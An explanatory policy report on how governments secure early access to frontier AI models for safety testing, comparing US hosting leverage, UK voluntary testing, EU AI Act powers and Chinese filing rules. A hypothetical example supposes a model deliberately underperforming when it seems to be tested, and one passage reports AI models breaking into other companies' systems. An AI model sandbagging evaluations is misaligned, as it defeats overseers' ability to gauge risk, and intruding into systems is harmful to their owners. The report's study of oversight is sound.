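# Hosting AI developers or controlling a large market: what gets governments early access to frontier models

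## What early access to a frontier model is, and what could make a developer grant it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, called frontier developers, train these models and usually decide when to release them and to whom. Since late 2023, a few governments have tested some of these models before the public could use them, but most never have. The United States hosts most of the leading developers. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary agreements and the skill of its testing institute, while the European Union relies on law that binds any company selling in its market. People disagree about which of these does most to secure early access, partly because they use "access" to mean both seeing a summary of test results and seeing a model's full inner workings.

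### Who makes the models and who tests them

Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are also American, and Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to Google's US parent company, Alphabet. Most of the other strong developers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Several of these Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. A government can download such an "open-weight" model to study it, but only after its release. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Governments that want early access are therefore mostly seeking it from American companies, and mostly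 for closed models, which customers can use only through an interface the developer controls.

Four public bodies come up repeatedly in that contest. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is small, with a budget of $10 million a year according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) and a staff of roughly 30 according to the Californian station KEYT.

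The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The first American, British and Japanese AI safety institutes, by contrast, had no regulatory powers, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024).

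ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps member states and EU institutions defend their networks. It is separate from the AI Office and does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models, so a developer can let ENISA use a model without letting the EU's AI regulator test it.

### Why a government tests before release

Some frontier models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and testers also check whether a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Misuse can start the day a model with such an ability is released. The developer can still tighten a closed model's safeguards or withdraw it, but some harm may already have occurred, and nobody can recall weights that have been published.

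Testing a model before release leaves more room to act on the results. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a developer can strengthen its safeguards against the specific attacks that testers used, or in areas where the model complied with plainly harmful requests. It can also postpone the launch, sell to fewer customers, or withhold the model. The government can use what it learns to warn hospitals or banks about what is coming. *AI Safety Institutes*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that only a state can run some tests, because they draw on secret information about weapons and threats.

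Early access testing does not certify a model as safe. AISI considers the science too young for that, and the trade association techUK (2024) described the institute's tests as early warnings from a body that is not a regulator. Unless a law provides otherwise, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

The earlier a developer learns of a problem, the more it can do about it before launch. AISI's quickest tests, which software runs and marks automatically, take a few days, or 1 to 2 weeks with checking and reporting. Its deepest tests, in which specialists spend long sessions trying to get dangerous help from the model, take several weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, reports that AISI received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before the model launched. That is barely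 enough time for the quick tests, and it leaves a developer almost no time to act on a bad result. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, objects to the whole approach in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argues that testing at the point of sale suits cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the buyer, but that an AI model can be dangerous before anyone buys it. For instance, thieves might steal it, or its developer might use it internally. A government that gets a model one week before launch has missed that period.

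### Four things that people call access

Suppose a Californian developer plans to launch a hypothetical model called Heron on 1 June. In April, it sends a foreign government a report describing the kinds of data used to train Heron, how the company tested it, and what the tests found. Officials then know what the company believes and where a problem might lie, but they cannot check any of the figures from documents alone.

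On 1 June the same officials can open an account and question Heron like any other customer. This is worth doing, and AISI tests models after launch as well as before, partly to have a baseline for judging new ones. But by then the public has Heron too. Charnock and colleagues add that safeguards on the commercial version can hide what the model can do, and that query limits may leave testers with too few results for sound statistics.

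A developer may also release a model only to chosen organisations. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company had judged Mythos too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for public release, the US station KQ2 reported, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit its own most advanced model to government-approved partners. Suppose Heron's developer releases it this way in May to forty banks, software firms and public agencies, so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. An agency on that list gains protection, but it has no say in whether Heron is fit for release, because the developer has already released it. The agency also has to work with whatever version and terms the developer chose.

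The dispute is over pre-deployment access, which means that a government's testers get Heron in April, before any outside customer has it, and report what they find before the developer finalises the launch. CAISI does some of its testing this way. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. When a release comes in stages, it can be unclear whether access counts as pre-deployment. A government that first tests Heron in May has missed the release to the forty organisations but is still ahead of the release to everyone else.

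### How deep the access goes

Even in April, what testers learn depends on what the developer lets them access. Suppose they set Heron 100 tasks, each a step in breaking into a simulated company network. The results that follow are invented to show how access can change what testers find.

With ordinary queries, the testers type requests and read the answers. Heron refuses 96 of the 100 tasks and completes the other 4. The testers learn that the safeguards stop most of these particular requests, but not what Heron could do for someone who found a better wording, and they cannot try every wording. Specialists call this black-box access because the tester cannot see inside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of current evaluations by outsiders.

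The developer then supplies a version of Heron without the training that teaches it to refuse, and switches off the filters that screen questions and answers. This version completes 55 tasks, which shows the testers roughly what Heron could do for someone who found a single reliable way around its safeguards. AISI calls access to such a "helpful only" version essential. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that the request is no longer unusual, at least from the American government.

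Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The testers read the chain of thought for each of the 45 failures and find that in 10 of them Heron had worked out the right step and then answered with something else. From the answers alone, the testers would have taken these 10 for ordinary mistakes. The score of 55 was therefore too low as a measure of Heron's ability. The testers now also worry that Heron may perform below its ability when the situation looks like a test.

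Testers can do the most with access to the weights, whether they hold them or work on them on the developer's servers. They can examine the model's internal signals while it computes an answer, and can train it further. After extra training on worked examples of break-ins, Heron completes 20 of the 35 tasks that had defeated it. A thief with the weights could do the same training, so any assessment of the danger of theft should assume a model that completes 85 tasks, rather than the 4 suggested by the first round of queries. Under intermediate arrangements, called grey-box access, the developer keeps the weights but might allow further training through an interface, or show the probability that the model gives to each possible next word.

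Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it, and time to study it as separate matters, and a government can do well on one and badly on another. Two days with the weights may well be worth less than a month with the helpful-only version. Readers can't tell most of this from a government's announcement alone that it has "access".

### Leverage as a comparison of costs

Leverage is anything a government can give, withhold or impose that makes a developer prefer granting access to refusing it. The developer grants access when refusing would leave it worse off than granting.

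G includes the staff time needed to set up the access, answer questions and guard against leaks, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. It also includes the risk that testers learn secrets, since an outsider can work out details of a model's size and design from next-word probabilities alone. Testers also end up with a list of ways around the safeguards, which would help an attacker if it leaked. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort such dangers into seven categories, from theft of the model to stolen passwords, and argue that fear of them leads developers to restrict access. Google supported that work. It concerns private evaluators, but a developer would have the same fears about a ministry. The tests may also turn up something that delays the launch. All of these burdens and risks tend to grow with the depth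 of access, so a government with enough leverage to query a model may not have enough to get its weights.

On the other side, R has a part that comes from threats and a part that comes from help. In symbols,

R = p × L + B

where L is the loss that the government could inflict, p is the developer's own estimate of the chance that it would do so, and B is the value of whatever the developer would forgo by refusing, such as expert testing that it could not easily get elsewhere. Suppose a government could cost the developer of Heron $500 million, but the developer puts the chance of that at 2 per cent and expects to lose nothing else. Then R is $10 million, and if granting access would cost $15 million, the developer refuses. A second government can inflict no loss at all. Its testers, however, offer work worth $8 million to the developer, and they are so careful and quick that granting them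 access costs only $5 million. That government gets in. Nobody can measure these quantities with any precision, but the sum shows why a big penalty on paper may achieve little, and why a government without penalties is not necessarily without leverage. Developers do often accept outside assessments that no law requires, as Charnock and colleagues note, so B must sometimes exceed G.

A host state is the state whose law reaches a developer's headquarters, staff and weights. It can make L very large and act fast. According to KQ2, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to pull Mythos and its public version, Fable, in 2026 by using an export control, a restriction on supplying technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

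A government with power over sales exercises it through market-access law, which requires anyone selling in its territory to meet its rules, wherever the seller is based. This limits L, because a developer can always leave the market and so cannot lose much more than the market is worth to it. One government can hold both kinds of power, as the United States does because it is both home to the developers and a large market for them.

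Being useful to the developer affects both B and G. AISI lowers G by making leaks less likely: it limits what each group of its staff can see and uses code names for companies and tests. Its technical team has tested more than 30 advanced models, and AISI's own explanation for why developers keep working with it is that its evaluations are rigorous and reproducible. But a tester whose only leverage is usefulness has few other ways to keep its access if a developer loses interest. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI might not get the two companies' latest models.

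## The case that hosting the developers decides who gets access

Unlike AISI, the US government can put heavy pressure on a reluctant developer, at least one based in California, without any AI-specific law. With a court's approval, it can search the company's offices and question its executives under oath. It can require a licence before foreigners use the company's technology. As a large customer, it can also cancel contracts or bar its other suppliers from using the company's products.

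A developer can escape a foreign regulator by leaving the market, perhaps within days. Leaving its home state would mean moving its staff and data centres, and officials could treat sending the weights abroad as an export that needs a licence. In the earlier example, Heron's developer faced an expected loss of only $10 million from the threat, less than the $15 million that granting access would cost. If the host state could destroy $50 billion of the company's value, a 1 in 1,000 chance of that happening would be an expected loss of $50 million. Officials would not have to make a threat, because the developer already knows what they could do.

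*Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios, 2026) similarly concluded in June that although the Trump administration's moves were not regulation in the European sense, they mattered more than any other government's because the most advanced models are American.

If this view is right, the US government's access should depend mainly on how much officials want it, and only a little on whether a statute requires it. The record since 2023 allows a rough check, because a legal duty began and ended in that time and the White House's interest in testing rose sharply in 2026.

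### A duty to report, then agreements to test

The first American measure, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

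Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. The order listed the tests of interest, including whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, or copy itself.

All this gave officials documents rather than models. A company that had tested its model carelessly could report, truthfully, that it had found nothing.

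Access to the models themselves came by agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that they were not legally binding, so the government could require paperwork from developers but could not enforce their promise of deeper access.

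President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, by the law firm Linklaters, interpreted the revocation as a signal that the new administration wanted a lighter touch. The agreements continued, however. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that many expected CAISI to shift from safety to speeding AI up, but it kept testing, and a spokesperson said in May 2026 that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were ongoing.

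For more than a year, two developers maintained agreements with a government that had dropped its reporting requirement and said it wanted less regulation. This fits the view that a host government can get access without a statute, but it fits at least as well with the view that the companies found the testing useful, since there was little sign in 2025 that refusing would hurt them.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the agreements allow testing on classified systems and let evaluators from across the government take part. CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the Commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed at least 40 evaluations, which make up most of its known record. All of them came before the government first used export controls against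 a model. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before the model's release, how long the testers had, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

The timing of the three new agreements suggests some pressure. The White House was already weighing an executive order on vetting new models, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans the week before. One option was a formal government review, but some officials preferred a system that gave the government first access without the power to block a release. Google therefore signed knowing that something stricter might follow. But agreements like these can take months to negotiate, and NIST said the new ones expanded existing work, so the prospect of an order may have hurried the signing without causing it.

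### The June order and its 30 days

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Linklaters judged the final text friendlier to industry than the leaked drafts.

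*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. It gives several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners with officials.

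The order provides for up to 30 days of access before a developer releases a model to partners. News reports, including PBS's and the AFP story that TechCentral.ie ran as *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), often described this as 30 days before *public* release. The difference matters when a release comes in stages. Suppose Heron goes to forty chosen organisations on 1 May and to the public on 1 June. Thirty days before the public release is 2 May, when the forty already have it. Thirty days before the release to partners is 1 April. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the order's terms.

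Officials who call the scheme voluntary rely on section 3(c), which provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. They therefore cannot cite the framework as legal grounds for stopping a launch. But the limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports. Ten days after the signing, Commerce used an export control against two Anthropic models, and it lifted the restriction within three weeks (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

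### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone at once. In late June, the White House offices for cyber security and for science and technology policy asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" it, in the words of Axios' source.

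OpenAI complied and released a limited preview on 26 June, saying it did so at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. Altman publicly called the change "bad news" and had told employees in a memo that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The restriction lasted about two weeks. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from a think tank that opposes much of the administration's policy.

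This is probably the best evidence for the power of a host state. Officials had already previewed the model's abilities, so they had some early access. They then got a change to the launch, a larger concession than a test, just by asking.

This episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI acted out of fear. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models under the export directive. The source also denied that the government was becoming more heavy-handed in general, and attributed the request to GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. A two-week delay hurts a company competing with rivals, but the company might accept it to stay on good terms with a government that regulates it, buys from it and could make its next launch harder. That would still be leverage, though milder than a threat to shut off the company's models.

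### Partner lists and Gold Eagle

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The June order had called for such a body to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and set priorities for distributing patches. The part of the order that creates the clearinghouse does not cover who may use a frontier model.

CNBC then reported that the programme would go further. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* states that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, "now require" government approval. Quartz (2026) drew on the same CNBC report but described a plan under which Gold Eagle would create a central body with authority over which partners get new models. Both accounts trace back to one or two unnamed people, so neither independently confirms the other.

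The White House disputed this. An official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily, and according to The Next Web the same official denied that the government approves AI releases. But officials could still approve the list of partners for a model without approving its release, and the June order already provides for developers and the government to select partners together. It is unclear whether a developer could insist on a partner that officials disliked. If it could not, the host state would control other organisations' access as well as its own.

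David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, objected for a different reason. He warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it restricted itself with rules that nobody else followed. The Chinese developer Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which matched or beat the leading American models on at least one independent benchmark.

### Closed models only

That worry seems to have shaped the review process that followed. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to settle the process, and Axios reported that it would cover only closed models. AFP thought the exemption for open models was probably meant to keep the United States competitive with China. Trump had said the week before that he did not want restrictions to leave the country in second place.

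Meta and Nvidia, which develop open models, are American companies like OpenAI, so the US government could use its power over them just as easily. It held back where doing so looked likely to help Chinese competitors. Hosting developers therefore gives a government the means to obtain access, but also a stake in their success, which can make it reluctant to press them.

The 60-day deadline passed on 1 August without a public announcement. The administration reportedly completed the framework a few days later but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check how long testers get with a model or whether they receive a version without safeguards. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, complained that the country still had no predictable process in law. In his view, a voluntary scheme covering only closed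 models puts all the uncertainty on a handful of companies.

### An accord with dates but no access

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump signed a safety accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to stop their AI tools from entering technical systems in unintended ways, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump compared the accord to a constitution. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that it left room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed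 and summarised part of the terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

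None of these commitments gives government testers access to a model. The companies hire the auditors, and committees of their own boards do the reviewing. Microsoft, which had signed with CAISI in May, is not among the six. The accord shows how easily a host state can bring the heads of rival companies together and get them to agree to deadlines. It is weak evidence about early access, except that it shows an administration under public pressure asking for less than it might have. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

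### How voluntary the agreements are

Sceptics of the hosting view point to CAISI's weakness. It cannot fine a developer, order it to hand over a model or delay a launch, so it has no power of its own over a company that stops cooperating. The June order gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber security agency CISA, and only a consulting role to NIST, CAISI's parent body. CAISI's leadership was also unsteady. Chris Fall became director in the spring after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days.

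The sceptics can add that the government needs these companies. In May 2026 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) agreed with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The department had been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", yet the White House was soon drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use the company's new models. The June order also instructs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate.

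A government that wants a product this much has good reason not to damage its maker. Developers also have political influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show that OpenAI got anything in return, but it weakens the claim that the company simply takes orders from the government.

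In the earlier formula, this dependence lowers p, the developer's estimate of its chance of being punished, but not L, the size of the loss, so a small p can still be enough. Before June 2026, a developer could reasonably have put p close to zero, but the export directive made that estimate hard to defend. Insurance Journal (2026) called the directive the most significant official intervention in an AI company's operations so far and saw it as a possible precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta.

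CAISI's lack of power then matters less, because a developer deals with the whole government. When CAISI asks for a model, the developer knows that another office of the Commerce Department controls exports and could restrict who may use the model. Lawyers would call this bargaining in the shadow of stronger powers, which neither side mentions but both take into account.

The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that "voluntary" is now only a label. It argues that the steps taken so far together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, and that the export directive is an implicit threat to every later model. It also points to government contracts, where the administration acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate its terms for work on classified systems, and OpenAI signed its own contract for such work the next day. The think tank is certain that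 OpenAI took note of both episodes. It probably did, but the argument rests on the order of events, and Altman's public complaint about GPT-5.6 concerned a request rather than a threat.

Officials have consistently denied that they run anything of the kind, including in section 3(c) and the reply to CNBC. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by the lawyers Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), records a further White House statement on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. These denials describe the law accurately, since no statute requires a developer to submit a model or wait for an answer. But they are hard to reconcile with what happened in practice, because Lutnick wanted to see GPT-5.6 "tested and approved" and OpenAI held back the model's broad launch until officials were satisfied.

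People close to the industry seemed to treat the decisions as real constraints. Investors and executives told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that they wanted rules rather than ad hoc decisions, and Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build with "a moving target". But some developers have asked for clearer federal rules, and Anthropic has urged stronger safeguards as models improve. A company can agree to testing because it thinks testing is right, because refusing looks dangerous, or for both reasons, and its conduct will look the same in each case.

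None of the disputes described here involved a developer refusing CAISI outright. Such a refusal would settle much of the question, because everyone could see whether the developer suffered for it. The record best supports the view that usefulness was enough to start American testing and keep it going through 2025, and that from June 2026 developers also had a serious reason to fear refusing. The claim that hosting decides everything is therefore somewhat too strong. Hosting explains why the US government could go beyond testing and change the GPT-5.6 launch, but it may not be what first persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic to let the testers in.

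### China as a second host state

China is the other country with several strong developers, and its government also sees many models before the public does, under written rules. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers the main chatbots.

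The company sends an account of its training data, safeguards and own test results to its local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials also put their own questions to the model. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The Measures also require companies to cooperate with later inspections and to explain their training data and algorithms on request.

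Host states other than the United States have this advantage too. Chinese developers cannot move abroad any more easily than American ones, and the Chinese government has used this to make government access a routine step before launch, whereas the American government has relied on agreements and requests.

Early access of this kind can still be shallow. China's February 2024 technical standard for these assessments deals mostly with forbidden content. For example, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking computer networks. The Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before it has to file.

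Another reason China is an imperfect test of the hosting view is that its filing duty applies to anyone who serves the public in mainland China, including foreign companies. That makes it a market-access law as well as a rule for domestic developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so the duty gives Beijing no early look at them. Moonshot and DeepSeek do comply, but they are based in China and also want Chinese customers, so we cannot tell from their compliance alone whether location or market access matters more.

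## The case that a large market can compel access

The European Union is a cleaner test than China of what control over a market can achieve. The EU has one well-known developer, the French company Mistral, but most of the models that worry its officials come from the United States. Those officials control the right to sell to about 450 million people, but they cannot search an office in San Francisco or stop an American company from sending its model abroad.

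Companies routinely accept a market's conditions in order to sell there. A Japanese carmaker that wants German customers builds cars that meet European safety rules, wherever its factory is. If the same is true of frontier models, a developer that wants European customers has to let European officials test its models, even if all its staff and computers are in California.

Leverage from a large market has some advantages over hosting developers. A law applies to every company that sells there, and it is harder to drop than a memorandum. It also doesn't depend on developers staying interested, as AISI's agreements do. The EU also has fewer leading developers to protect than the United States, where concern for protecting them seems to have limited the review process to closed models.

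### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad through ordinary business decisions. A company facing a strict new EU rule decides whether to stay in the European market and, if it stays, whether to sell one compliant product everywhere or keep a separate version for the rest of the world. If it sells the compliant product everywhere, people in other countries get protections that their own legislators never passed. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding that 58 per cent of popular websites offered Americans the GDPR rights to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere.

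Early access depends mostly on whether a developer stays in Europe and obeys the law. If it does, European officials can use whatever testing rights the law gives them, whether or not anyone else benefits.

Bradford listed five conditions for the effect: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict rules, targets that cannot easily escape, and products that are costly to split into versions. Siegmann and Anderljung adapted them to AI in August 2022. The AI Act was then still a proposal with no special rules for general-purpose models, so their conclusions were forecasts.

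The EU is a large market for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the world market at a minimum of 15 per cent, based on three rough estimates: about 20 per cent from AI spending in 2021, 22 per cent from software sales, and at least 15 per cent from its share of the world economy. They also argued that the effect is stronger when a few multinational companies dominate, because each has enough European revenue to absorb the fixed costs of complying. Frontier developers fit that description well. But the estimates cover all kinds of AI, and Europe's share of Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue could be quite different.

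Capacity to regulate includes expertise and the power to punish. The EU has the power to punish, but Siegmann and Anderljung warned that its capacity might be weaker in AI than in other fields. Some AI Office staff seemed to agree in spring 2026. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* cites a Politico report that officials thought the office was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis.

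The condition on strict rules is met only if the EU asks for more than other countries on at least one point, since companies would otherwise already comply. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the United States to remain less strict, and they were right about written duties on developers. But the American framework provides for up to 30 days of government access to a model before partners receive it, and China requires a filing before a public launch. The EU's law may well be the least demanding of the three on timing.

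Regulation is easier to escape in some markets than in others. An investor can move money from Frankfurt to Singapore in an afternoon, but few Europeans would move abroad to use a chatbot. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought European consumers were unlikely to buy elsewhere. They were less sure about sellers, who might respond to strict rules by launching products later in Europe. Such a delay would be a particular problem for early access, because it would also postpone the date from which EU law clearly applies to the model.

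The last condition concerns the cost of keeping two versions. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profits that a company would make outside the EU in each case. In simplified form, it sells its compliant version everywhere if

S₁ − C₁ > S₂ − C₂ − D

where S₁ is what the compliant version earns outside the EU and C₁ is the cost of keeping it compliant there. S₂ and C₂ are the same quantities for a separate version that ignores the EU's rules, and D is the extra cost of maintaining both versions.

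Suppose an EU rule affected what data Heron could learn from. Outside Europe, a compliant Heron would earn $900 million, or $890 million after $10 million in compliance costs. A non-compliant Heron would earn $920 million there but need its own $100 million training run, leaving $820 million. The company would therefore sell the compliant version everywhere. If the rule instead only required a filter on Heron's answers, which the company could switch off outside Europe for $1 million, the non-compliant version would leave $919 million, and the company would keep two versions. Siegmann and Anderljung call the expensive kind of split "early forking" because the versions separate near the start of development.

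A developer can show Heron to officials in Brussels and refuse officials in Tokyo without making a second version or incurring extra cost. If the Europeans find a flaw and the developer fixes it in the model's weights, Japanese users benefit too, but the Japanese government still hasn't seen the model. The Brussels effect could therefore spread European safety practices around the world without giving any other government access.

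### What the AI Act lets officials demand

The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as the risk of major accidents, attacks on critical services or help with making weapons. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains that the law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ figure and can also designate individual models as having systemic risk.

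Officials may hear about such a model early. A developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, developers can know this before training ends because training takes so much planning (the Council of the EU published the full text in 2024). The recitals also describe early notice as especially important for open-source models, because the law is harder to enforce after their release. So the AI Office might know months in advance that Heron is coming, but it would not have the model itself.

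Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to track and report serious incidents. Under a recital, the evaluations should take place "in particular" before the model first goes on the market, but the developer may use its own staff or outside testers, as appropriate. A developer can therefore meet the evaluation duty without giving any government access to the model.

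The AI Office can check the developer's work by asking for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* sets a low threshold for these requests. The Commission may ask for the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess the developer's compliance. It may also ask on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, if the panel justifies its request. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers.

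The bar is higher for access to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and must have one of two grounds for an evaluation. The first is to check whether the developer is complying, if the information obtained under Article 91 proved insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, and it doesn't require officials to exhaust their requests for documents first. The AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can ask for access through an interface or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

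That wording left open how deep the access could go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch what the testers try. Developers must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation, a rule that would probably cover safeguards that make a model refuse test questions. CAISI's voluntary agreements give American testers no comparable legal right.

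When the Commission judges whether an evaluator is independent, it must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers already hire many of the people who are good at this work, so a strict reading of this rule could leave the Commission with few candidates.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it, where "necessary and appropriate". A developer can avoid these requests by offering its own commitments, which the Commission may then make legally binding.

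These measures are called requests, but developers can be fined for ignoring them. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that does so intentionally or negligently risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing access to a model. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a large company can face a large fine even if it does little business in Europe.

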